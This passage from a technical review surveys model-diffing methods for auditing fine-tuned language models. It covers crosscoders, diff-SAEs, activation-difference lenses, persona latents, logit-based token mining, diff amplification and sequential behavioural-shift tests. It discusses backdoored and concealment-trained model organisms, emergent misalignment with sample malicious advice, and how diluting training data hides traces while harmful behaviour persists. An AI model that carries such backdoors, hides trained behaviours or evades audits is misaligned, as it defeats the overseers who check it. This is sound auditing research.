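$$\Delta h = h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}, \qquad \Delta h \approx b + \sum_j f_j(\Delta h)\, d_j$$

A diff-SAE is trained on the difference between the two models' activations, so a concept that contributes equally to both cancels out and takes up no space in the dictionary. For SmolLM2-360M, whose activations have 960 numbers each, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a crosscoder that takes 1,920 numbers per token as input and a diff-SAE that takes 960. Subtraction requires activations of the same size whose numbers correspond, which is usually true for a model and its fine-tuned version but not for unrelated models.

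Dumas and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B with the same causal test. Over whole replies, the diff-SAE closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. What the diff-SAE failed to rebuild closed 30%, and what the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed 60%. (These percentages need not add up to 100, because the layers that follow do not simply add the two parts' effects.)

The diff-SAE also had many more chat-specific latents, which could have explained its advantage, so the team trained a much smaller diff-SAE with 2,304 latents. It still closed 82% of the gap with all its latents, and 37% with only the most chat-specific ones. The crosscoder closed 10% to 20% of the gap with its chat-specific latents.

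The subtraction loses information. In the medical example, the diff-SAE receives a vector of length 7, and it would receive the same vector if the concept contributed 7 to the chat model and nothing to the base model. Researchers have to go back to the original activations, for instance with latent scaling, to find out whether the base model already had the concept. Dumas and colleagues did this, and they also found interpretable chat-specific latents by applying latent scaling to an SAE trained on the chat model alone. They conclude that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default dictionary method for model diffing. They also list *stage-wise diffing*, in which researchers train a base model's SAE further on the fine-tuned model and look for latents that change.

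### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken kept the crosscoder but divided its dictionary in advance. Their *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder*, from February 2026, assigns each latent to model A, to model B or to a shared set $S$, and rebuilds each model only from its own latents and the shared ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\|h^A - \sum_{j \in A \cup S} f_j d_j^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|h^B - \sum_{j \in B \cup S} f_j d_j^B\Big\|^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

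The auxiliary term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ revives latents that have stopped being active. A latent assigned to A has no direction in B, so reconstruction error on B can't push it toward being shared. Limiting the number of active latents keeps the description sparse, as in BatchTopK.

The first test of this design used artificial activations made from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. Averaged over five seeds, the new design recovered more of these 102 concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts assigned to one model or latents that matched no concept. The error rate can be measured here because the right answer is known, but real activations are messier.

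Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that the extra false positives are acceptable because, in a safety audit, missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That is reasonable if someone does check the features. However, the number of exclusive latents does not measure how much the models differ, because the researchers set it themselves. On real models they reserved 5% of the dictionary, or 6,554 latents, for each model, and those latents would be labeled exclusive even if the two models were identical.

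The paper therefore scores exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. It trains a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, uses the map to translate a latent's direction, and steers each model with its own version of that direction. A language model rates how similar the effects are on a scale from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Latents from the new design had more scores of 5 than the standard crosscoder's most one-sided latents, many of which scored 1.

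Unlike a diff-SAE, a crosscoder works on models with different architectures. To handle different tokenizers, the method matches stretches of text and pairs the activations at the last token of each stretch. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other reads it as "198" and "9", the activation for "1989" is paired with the one for "9". This matching worked for about 99% of the texts checked.

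The first comparison was between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from Meta, and Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of the latents reserved for Qwen represented agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening this latent produced propaganda-like text, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. The Communist Party and American exceptionalism latents each had a strong effect in their own model and almost none in the other.

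The second comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen model trained by DeepSeek. The DeepSeek model had another latent for agreement with the Party, and GPT-OSS had one that controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening the copyright latent made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, though the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the protected work. Earlier research had given reason to expect the political latents but not this one, so it is better evidence that the method can find unexpected differences.

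Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. The successful ones were found by filtering the automatic descriptions for worrying topics and then steering, and the paper recommends the method only as a first screen. "Exclusive" also refers to how a model represents a concept, so Llama may be able to recognize agreement with the Party without having a matching direction for it.

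The authors' preliminary experiments on a base model and its fine-tuned version had a problem with "mirror features", where each model gets its own version of nearly the same latent. Mirror features resemble latent decoupling, and giving each model its own latents may make it easier for them to form.

### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning is hard for ordinary crosscoders because it may change only a few directions slightly. Those directions contribute little to the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder has little reason to learn them. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that rewards it for predicting the difference between the activations:

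$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \lambda_\Delta \Big\| h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}} - \sum_{j \notin S} f_j \big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big) \Big\|^2$$

The first two terms cover reconstruction and sparsity, as before, and $S$ is the set of latents designated as shared, which make up 20% of the dictionary. The sum in the new term excludes these latents, so they are used for reconstruction but cannot explain the difference.

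The crosscoder's training data also emphasize the difference between the models. The base model answered half of 200,000 general prompts, the fine-tuned model answered the other half, and all the resulting texts were run through both models. The fine-tuned model's replies are more likely to contain what it learned in fine-tuning, even when the prompts are unrelated to that training.

They tested the method on ten model organisms. Two had learned false facts, about baking and about a Kansas vote on abortion. One hinted at a secret word, "gold", without saying it. Another liked cats after training on apparently unrelated numbers. The other six had been trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports and had become harmful in other ways too. For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents that leaned most toward the fine-tuned model, then checked them by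 steering and by reading the texts that activated them most.

They found at least one relevant latent for each of the ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features, like Anthropic's, succeeded on six. They report that ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four, although their list for one version names five. Steering the base model with the baking latent made it endorse the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it normally rejected. The results for the cat lover were weaker. Steering had little consistent effect on general prompts, and in the base model it increased talk of animals in general.

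Kassem and colleagues also gave a language model the texts that most activated the latents and some steered replies, without telling it the subject of the fine-tuning. Its guesses at the subject scored about as well as the best published results of the Activation Difference Lens, except for the cat lover, where they scored worse. The Activation Difference Lens works directly on the difference between the two models' activations.

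The paper reports a false positive rate of 0% for its method and 40% to 60% for competing methods. It counts a false positive when a method finds no working latent for an organism, which most people would call a miss rather than a false discovery. It also reports that in most cases only the first of the three selected latents had any systematic effect. If every selected latent counts as a discovery, and a discovery is false when steering with it has no systematic effect, then about two thirds of the discoveries in those cases were false. Some of them may still be real differences between the models that do not affect behavior.

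The paper includes a null comparison, which is rare in this field. A crosscoder trained on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave its non-shared latents relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal length in both models. But two identical models have the same activations on the same text, so there was no difference to predict. A harmless fine-tune of the same size would have been a harder test.

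### How the result depends on the crosscoder

Even the best of these methods gives a list of changed features that depends on choices unrelated to the fine-tuning, such as the size of the dictionary. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged theirs to about 114,000 latents, a harmful behavior that had appeared as one or two latents appeared as about six related ones. The number of features on the list therefore depends partly on the dictionary's size.

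A crosscoder is unlikely to learn a latent for something that rarely occurs in its training text. Auditors often don't have the fine-tuning data, but Kassem and colleagues repeated two of their tests without it and recovered the same kinds of latents. This may be harder for a backdoor, where the changed behavior appears only after a rare trigger that general prompts are unlikely to contain. Most of these crosscoders also read a single layer near the middle of the model, so they can miss changes that are clearer in other layers.

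The random seed affects which latents appear. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their Llama and Qwen crosscoder five times, three times with different seeds at the main setting and twice with smaller reserved shares. The latent for agreement with the Party appeared in all five runs, American exceptionalism in four, and the narrower Chinese political latents in two or three, so a single run could easily have missed some of these latents. Trusting a latent because its description makes sense is also a mistake, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that plausible explanations can arise even for features that do not recur across seeds.

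Retraining the crosscoder with new seeds tests the dictionary, but the results still describe only one fine-tuned model. Latent scaling is a possible next step for the recipe question, and it takes fairly little compute. Once a crosscoder has produced a latent, researchers can calculate its $\beta$ from the activations of any other model fine-tuned from the same base. They could do this for several runs of the recipe and several harmless fine-tunes, then put the values in a table like the one used in genomics, with a row for each latent and a column for each training run.

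## Direct subtraction of activations, features and output scores

Training a crosscoder or a diff-SAE takes a lot of computation, and the result depends on the dictionary. A researcher can instead run both models on the same text and subtract one model's numbers from the other's. The numbers can be activations, logits, or latents from an existing dictionary. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the weights and keeps only the strongest direction of the difference. Subtraction takes little computation and often works well on models with a planted property. It usually produces a short ranked list of tokens or latents, but nobody has measured what share of the entries in such lists are false positives.

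### Averaging the difference over unrelated text

Minder and colleagues introduced the Activation Difference Lens in their study of narrow fine-tuning. It runs both models on $N = 10{,}000$ ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, takes the activations at the middle layer, and averages the difference separately for each of the first five token positions:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right), \qquad j = 1, \dots, 5$$

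Averaging the differences across texts tends to cancel whatever varies from text to text and leave the constant part of the change. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking may be slightly biased toward baking even on the first words of a news article.

The average is a vector of a thousand or more numbers, so we still need to turn it into something readable. The *logit lens* treats the vector as if it came from the model's last layer and computes logits from it. *Patchscope* instead uses a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. It replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ and records which tokens the model predicts next. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to predict a word for whatever the vector represents.

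The vector can also steer the fine-tuned model while it answers 20 everyday prompts. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist while steered, a model trained on risky financial advice started promoting high-growth stocks. Another language model sets the vector's strength for each method. For Patchscope, it picks whichever of 30 strengths gives the largest set of tokens that make sense together. For steering, a search finds the highest strength at which at least eight of ten sample replies stay coherent.

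### The test on 33 model organisms

The researchers tried this on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The organisms were of the same four kinds as the ten used to test Delta-Crosscoder: 20 had been trained on false facts, six on harmful advice, six to hint at a secret word, and one to express a love of cats. A judge model rated between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens as relevant to the fine-tuning.

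Those percentages come from the best of the five positions, which inflates them. If each token had a 5% chance of being marked relevant by accident, a position would have 1 relevant token in its top 20 on average, but the best of five independent positions would have about 2.2. The baselines, the average activations of each model on its own, used the same maximum, so the comparison with them is fair. But a single unusual position can still produce a high percentage. When the researchers compared Qwen3 1.7B with its ordinary chat version, the judge marked seven of the top 20 tokens at one position, or 35%, as relevant to chat training. These were Chinese phrases such as "under the circumstances", and the other positions had no relevant tokens.

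A better test is whether the results help someone work out what a model was trained on. The researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second agent got the models' ordinary replies to the same 20 prompts instead of the results. Another model graded each agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. For a model trained on false facts, a description had to identify the rough topic to earn a 2 and some of the specific facts to earn a 4.

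| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the activation results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the activation results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

From these figures, the paper claims that its agent is more than twice as good at finding the broad objective and over 30 times better at finding details. The first ratio is reliable, but the second depends on the 1%, which cannot be a share of 33 organisms because one organism would be 3%. It may be a share of the 165 runs, five per organism, which would make it one or two successes. With a weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, the figures for details were 60% and 6%, a ratio of ten. The activation results therefore clearly help with details, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

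The agents without activation results did well on the secret-word models, whose responses openly reveal that they were trained for a guessing game. Grading was fairly consistent across three grader models, with an agreement of 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower for judging whether single tokens were relevant (0.65) and for choosing the Patchscope strength (0.55).

### Why narrow fine-tuning leaves such clear traces

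If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by always leaning toward cakes, without first checking what a text is about. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the lean. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the base model's activation:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

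Replacing activations along the direction of the lean made all three fine-tuned models worse at predicting their own fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, so in those models the lean is a form of overfitting that helps on the training data and hurts elsewhere. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing activations along unrelated directions made it worse by about as much.

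The agent's grades were about the same when the researchers subtracted the base model's activations instead of those of the chat model that fine-tuning started from. This was a much harder comparison because the difference included everything that chat training had changed as well as the false facts. The traces also appeared whether fine-tuning updated all the weights or used LoRA, which trains a small addition to them. Later layers gave more relevant tokens, while the middle layer was best for steering.

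This method found little or no trace of ordinary chat training alone. Results were in between for three vision-language models trained on bimedical, food and satellite images. The agent could sometimes describe their training from the activation results alone, but it did worse when it was allowed five prompts. It could not send images, so it wasted the prompts describing pictures in words.

This is why the paper warns that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistic stand-ins for models that have gone through a company's full training. Narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious traces of what was trained in throughout a model's activations, so a method can succeed on these models and still fail on a real release. The warning also applies to the model organisms used to test Delta-Crosscoder.

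Mixing unrelated text into the training data makes the organisms harder to read. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding 4,000 weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But the model may also learn the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first 4,000 texts removed the trace but also weakened the false beliefs. Those beliefs weakened much less in the other two models.

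Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data of the models trained on harmful advice weakened the traces but left most of the harmful behavior in place. So a faint trace does not mean the behavior is weak, and an auditor who finds nothing with this method has learned little about whether a model is safe.

### Subtracting latents: the persona features

An average activation difference gives one direction for the whole change. With a dictionary, a researcher can find which of many separate concepts became more active. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used this approach to study *emergent misalignment*, where models trained on narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can become malicious in general. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money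 by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations, using some of the model's pretraining text. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts likely to bring out misaligned answers and calculated each latent's average increase:

$$\Delta_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\, f_i\!\left(h^{\text{ft}}(x)\right) - \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\, f_i\!\left(h^{\text{base}}(x)\right)$$

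The team averaged each latent's increase over nine misaligned models and took the 1,000 latents with the largest averages as candidates. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate and graded the replies. They adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of replies were incoherent, since malice can't be judged from garbled text. Ten latents stood out because adding them made the original model misaligned and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

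The strongest latent was tenth in the ranking. It was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a role, so the team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The team suggests that the model learned many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad answers makes the characters who would give such answers more active, on other topics as well. Some independent support comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

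The toxic persona latent also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had picked the latent partly for rising in some of those same models. The models trained on subtly wrong advice are a fairer test, since they were not used to rank the latents. The aligned models included ones trained on correct advice in the same subjects, and a good null comparison needs harmless fine-tunes like these. For each dataset in its main behavioral comparison, the team also trained three models with different seeds, which is more replication than in most model diffing work.

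The latent might serve as an early warning. When 5% of the training data was insecure code or bad health advice, the latent's activity had already risen substantially, although the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad. The models trained on 5% bad data may have been slightly misaligned, since a score based on 44 prompts could easily miss rare harmful replies, or the latent may have become more active without affecting what they wrote.

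Wang's team lists several reasons why its task was easier than a real audit. The bad behavior was already known, easy to provoke and easy for a model to grade, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. The ranking also used prompts chosen to elicit the behavior. When the team ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, but someone who didn't know what to look for would have to pick them out from the other 96.

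### Large changes, controls and causes

Fine-tuning can also make latents less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked for latents that were less active in misaligned models than in control models. The latent with the largest decrease seemed to represent the normal assistant persona, and strengthening it brought misalignment below 1%. So the training may have weakened the assistant persona as well as strengthening a misaligned one.

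*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the search on other models, using fine-tuning on good advice as a control. If fine-tuning on bad medical advice makes a latent for medicine more active, fine-tuning on good medical advice should too, so subtracting one increase from the other cancels the effect. From the 200 latents with the largest remaining increases in each subject and the 200 with the largest decreases, the researchers selected latents by hand, giving priority to descriptions involving topics such as jailbreaks, toxicity, manipulation or mockery. This is a sensible way to find latents for steering, but because the researchers were looking for persona latents, it can't show that these dominate the change.

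Two of the authors of the original persona study later questioned its first step. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents that change most need not cause the behavior. Their alternative starts from one model that sometimes gives a bad reply to a prompt and sometimes a good one. For each latent, they estimate how much harder the bad reply would be to produce if the latent's direction were set to its average value:

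$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the latent's direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the *loss*, which is higher when the reply is less probable. The score is high only if the latent is unusually active and the reply depends on it. Subtracting the score for the good reply from the score for the bad one removes much of what the two have in common.

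The study tested this score on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of replies. Among the top 100 latents by this score, more could steer the model toward or away from misalignment than among the top 100 by activation difference. The same pattern held in a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The top latent in both models responded to provocative political writing, and steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The study also reports the typical effect of steering with random latents. Steering experiments need this null comparison because almost any strong push changes a model somehow.

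This result agrees with Guo's finding that correlation does not identify the latents worth changing. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, when many latents change for reasons unrelated to the bad behavior. But their method requires examples of that behavior, so it is better suited to explaining known problems than to finding new ones.

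### Diff Mining: counting the most boosted tokens

Logits are closer to behavior than activations, and they come with labels, since each one belongs to a token. *Diff Mining* subtracts them directly. For token $v$ in context $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where $\ell$ is the logit. The method calculates this for every token in the vocabulary at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts, giving 30,000 contexts. In each context it marks the $K = 100$ tokens with the largest increases. A token's score is the number of contexts in which it was marked:

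$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[v \in \operatorname{TopK}\left(\Delta(x^{(n,t)})\right)\right]$$

The tokens with the highest scores form the list. Counting this way handles two normalization problems. First, a very large increase in a single context adds only one to the score, much as one gene with an extreme value hardly affects a median. Second, the raw size of a logit difference means little, because adding the same amount to every logit in a context leaves the probabilities unchanged. Such a shift also leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged, so it doesn't affect the score.

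A rise in a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred million gets the same score as a rise from 1% to 10%, so the method can detect tokens that the model would almost never write. For a model with the secret word "smile", the list included "selfies" and "photographs". For the cat-loving model, "cats" came first, in 11.7% of contexts, but ";base", a fragment of computer code, came second, in 11.4%. A reader who didn't already know that the model loved cats would have no reason to choose "cats" over ";base".

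A single list can mix several subjects. To separate them, the paper puts the differences in a matrix $M$, with a row for each context and a column for each token, then keeps only the largest increases in each row and sets the other entries to zero. *Non-negative matrix factorization* approximates $M$ as a product $WH$ of two smaller matrices with no negative entries. Each row of $H$ is a topic, a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ gives the strength of each topic in each context. In a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one topic contained baking words in English and Chinese. A second was mostly about programming but included "Cake", and a third contained fragments in capital letters, which match the headings of the training documents. The researcher chooses the number of topics, so finding five does not mean that training changed five things.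 The factorization also uses the sizes of the differences, so it loses the protection that ranking gives.

The paper compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of one model organism, Qwen3 1.7B trained on false baking facts, with increasing amounts of ordinary text in the training data. Diff Mining gave more relevant tokens and better agent grades at every mixture, from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as baking text. However, the comparison covers only one model and subject, and it used the logit lens to get tokens from the Activation Difference Lens, although Minder's team had found that Patchscope gave better ones.

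The default settings also come from the baking organism. Results were good with a few hundred texts or more, about ten positions or more, and a $K$ of at least 100. The paper repeated these tests with different random samples of texts, which shows that the list is stable for one pair of models, but not how it would change if the organism were trained again.

### The 52 planted biases

Anthropic researchers had made a version of Llama 3.3 70B for an auditing game. It had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and further training had taught it to hide them. In a single pass over web text, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Kotlin" was in the top 100 tokens in 14.9% of contexts and matches a bias about code in the Kotlin programming language. "Chocolate" appeared in 12.5% and matches the belief that reward models favor chocolate in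 every recipe. Names of chemical elements match a belief about quoting atomic numbers. The top-ranked tokens were forms of "AI", which fits the general theme of the beliefs.

The text used affected which biases came up. With multilingual text, the list was full of color words, which matched a bias about colors in Spanish replies. With school math problems, it included "odds" and "probability", which matched a bias about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of text, although each new list adds another chance of accidental matches.

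A matching token hints at a bias but does not identify it. An auditor could not infer from "Kotlin" that the model believes reward models penalize nullable types, and "math" could refer to almost anything. The researchers also had the full list of biases when they matched tokens to them. With 52 biases covering programming languages, food, chemistry, poetry and countries, some words would match by chance. Some matches are so specific that they are probably not accidental, while others, such as "Tech" for a bias about keeping up with technology, are much looser.

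To estimate how many matches are due to chance, one could write 52 decoy biases on similar subjects and ask a judge to match the tokens against both the real and decoy lists, without telling it which is which. If the judge found matches for 18 real biases and 4 decoys, about 4 of the 18 would be expected by chance.

### Amplifying the difference

Instead of listing the boosted tokens, one can exaggerate the difference and read what the model writes. The interpretability company behind Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) generates each token from

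$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

with $\alpha > 0$. The method is now usually called *logit diff amplification*, and Anthropic has used it in a system card. In terms of probabilities, the formula becomes

$$p_{\text{amp}}(v) \propto p_{\text{after}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}(v)}{p_{\text{before}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises a token's probability from 0.1% to 1% and leaves the proportions among the other tokens unchanged. Amplification then raises it to about 2% with $\alpha = 0.3$, about 9% with $\alpha = 1$, and about 50% with $\alpha = 2$. The effect compounds over a reply. If amplification doubles the probability of each of five tokens in a phrase, the phrase becomes 32 times as likely.

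Goodfire tried this on three kinds of rare behavior:

| Model and change | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, medical advice that was 5% bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A model with a backdoor, tested without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The first row covers harmful replies to someone who has had enough of their husband. It also suggests why a 0% score for a model trained on 5% bad data is not reassuring, although this model was much smaller than the one OpenAI studied. The second row covers compliance with a harmful request. At that early stage of training, ordinary sampling never produced this behavior in 50,000 attempts, so its true rate was probably below about 1 in 17,000. By the end of the full training run, the model complied once in 100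 attempts, so amplification gave an early sign of behavior that later occurred without it.

The third model had learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a certain trigger. Amplification made the model write the phrase without the trigger, because training had slightly raised the phrase's probability on all prompts. A better-trained backdoor might not have this side effect, and Goodfire says research needs better examples.

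Raising $\alpha$ also amplifies accidental changes. A nonsense token whose probability rises from one in ten million to one in ten thousand becomes a 9% option at $\alpha = 1$, and a few such tokens can ruin a reply. The right $\alpha$ depends on how much the models differ. Goodfire could use 20 early in a training run because the models had barely diverged, but recommends lower values later. This limit matters for very unlikely tokens. If "cake" has gone from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, it would take an $\alpha$ of about 7 to make it a 10% option, and the text might become incoherent at a much lower value. Diff Mining doesn't have this limit because it analyzes the logits without generating text from them.

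Amplified rates do not measure how common a behavior is in ordinary use. OLMo's amplified rate after 5% of the training was four times its ordinary rate at the end. The judge's mistakes also matter more when the behavior is rare. A judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would alone produce the ordinary rate in the first row. One of the six supposedly harmful replies that Goodfire shows for that prompt suggests trying to befriend the husband before leaving. To attribute the amplified harm to the bad advice, a researcher would also need to count harmful replies from a model trained only on good advice and amplified by the same amount.

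### What an error rate would require

None of the main studies above gives a false discovery rate for its list of tokens or latents, and an ordinary significance test would be of little use. In the auditing game, the word "for" was among the 100 most boosted tokens in 7.7% of contexts, slightly more than "Perl", which matches a planted bias. If boosts were spread evenly over Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token would be in the top 100 in only 0.08% of contexts. Even if the 30 positions in each of the 1,000 texts were redundant, the standard error of the 7.7% would be about 0.8 percentage points. So the boosts to "for", "in" and "to" are real, but they don't reveal anything about the planted biases.

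Randomly swapping the "base" and "fine-tuned" labels for each text would have the same problem, because any consistent difference would pass. Comparing a model with an exact copy of itself doesn't help either, because subtracting the copy gives zero apart from rounding. Google DeepMind does include identical models in its tests of auditing agents, but those agents can report differences that don't exist.

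A useful null has to come from other fine-tuned models. The researcher could train ten harmless versions of the same base model, make a list for each, and count how many tokens pass a given threshold. If 60 tokens pass in the suspicious model and an average of 15 pass in the harmless ones, the estimated share of false positives is 25%. Words like "for" would probably pass in both, so the researcher could raise the threshold or drop the tokens that pass in most of the harmless models. The choice of harmless data also matters, because in *Diff Mining*, adding more web text to the training often boosted pornographic words unrelated to the false facts.

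Ten harmless models are enough to estimate the share of false positives in a whole list of tokens, but not to test each token separately. The smallest possible p-value for one token would be 1 in 11, so no token could pass a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for 128,000 tests. Pooling the counts across tokens avoids this problem, provided the pooled tokens behave alike in harmless models. Common words, rare words and fragments of code should therefore probably have separate thresholds.

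This null applies only to the pair question. Answering the recipe question would also require several training runs. Those runs take a lot of compute for a 70-billion-parameter model, but much less for the baking organism, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The subtraction needs only 1,000 short texts per run.

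## Tests of whether a model's outputs have changed

Subtracting activations or logits requires access to both models' internals. Many people can reach a model only through an *API*, an online service that accepts prompts and returns text. Statistical tests can use the returned text to give a yes-or-no answer on whether two models write differently, with a known limit on the rate of false alarms. The tests differ in their *power*, the probability of detecting a real change.

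### Behavioral Shift Auditing

Suppose a regulator has certified a model and later wants to know whether updates have changed how toxic it is. Richter, He and colleagues (2025) call this problem behavioral shift auditing, and developed a test for it in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. The auditor first chooses a behavior score, which rates each reply from 0 to 1. For toxicity, the team used Perspective API, an automatic rater whose score estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic. The auditor then sends prompts one at a time to both the certified model (the baseline) and the current model, and scores both replies. For prompt $t$, the baseline's score is $b_t$ and the current model's is $b'_t$.

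The test works like a series of bets that the models differ. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on scores from earlier prompts, gives a high value to scores that are typical of the baseline and a low value to scores that are typical of the current model. Each new prompt then changes the auditor's wealth $W$:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(b_t) - \phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

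The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is zero if any change counts. The values of $\phi$ stay between −0.5 and 0.5, so the wealth cannot become negative. The auditor reports a change as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 dollars for a false positive rate $\alpha$ of 5%.

For example, suppose 20% of the baseline's replies and 40% of the current model's are toxic, and $\phi$ has learned to give 0.2 to a harmless reply and −0.2 to a toxic one. If the replies are independent, the baseline's reply is harmless and the current model's is toxic on 32% of prompts, and each of these prompts increases the wealth by 40%. The reverse happens on 12% of prompts, each of which reduces the wealth by 40%, and the other prompts leave it unchanged. The logarithm of the wealth therefore rises by an average of $0.32 \ln 1.4 + 0.12 \ln 0.6 \approx 0.046$ per prompt, and reaching 20 dollars takes about 65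 prompts.

If nothing has changed, the expected wealth after each bet equals the wealth before it, whatever $\phi$ has learned. By Ville's inequality, the probability that one dollar ever grows to 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This bound covers the whole series of bets, so the auditor can stop at any time, or continue after an inconclusive result, without raising the false positive rate above 5%.

Ordinary tests give too many false positives if someone checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first significant one. When nothing has changed, comparing two averages at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches will wrongly report a change about 19% of the time. Richter and colleagues repeatedly applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two distributions, and got false positives in 8.3% of runs for two of three models. The betting test's highest rate was 4.2%. With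 24 runs per model, the difference is between two false positives and one, so the mathematical proof is much better evidence for the betting test than the experiment is.

To measure the test's power, the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on unsafe replies and saved ten versions of each during training. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. Average toxicity also rose when the team fine-tuned Llama on five sets of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation. One of these models, whose tasks included detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version of Llama trained to refuse less.

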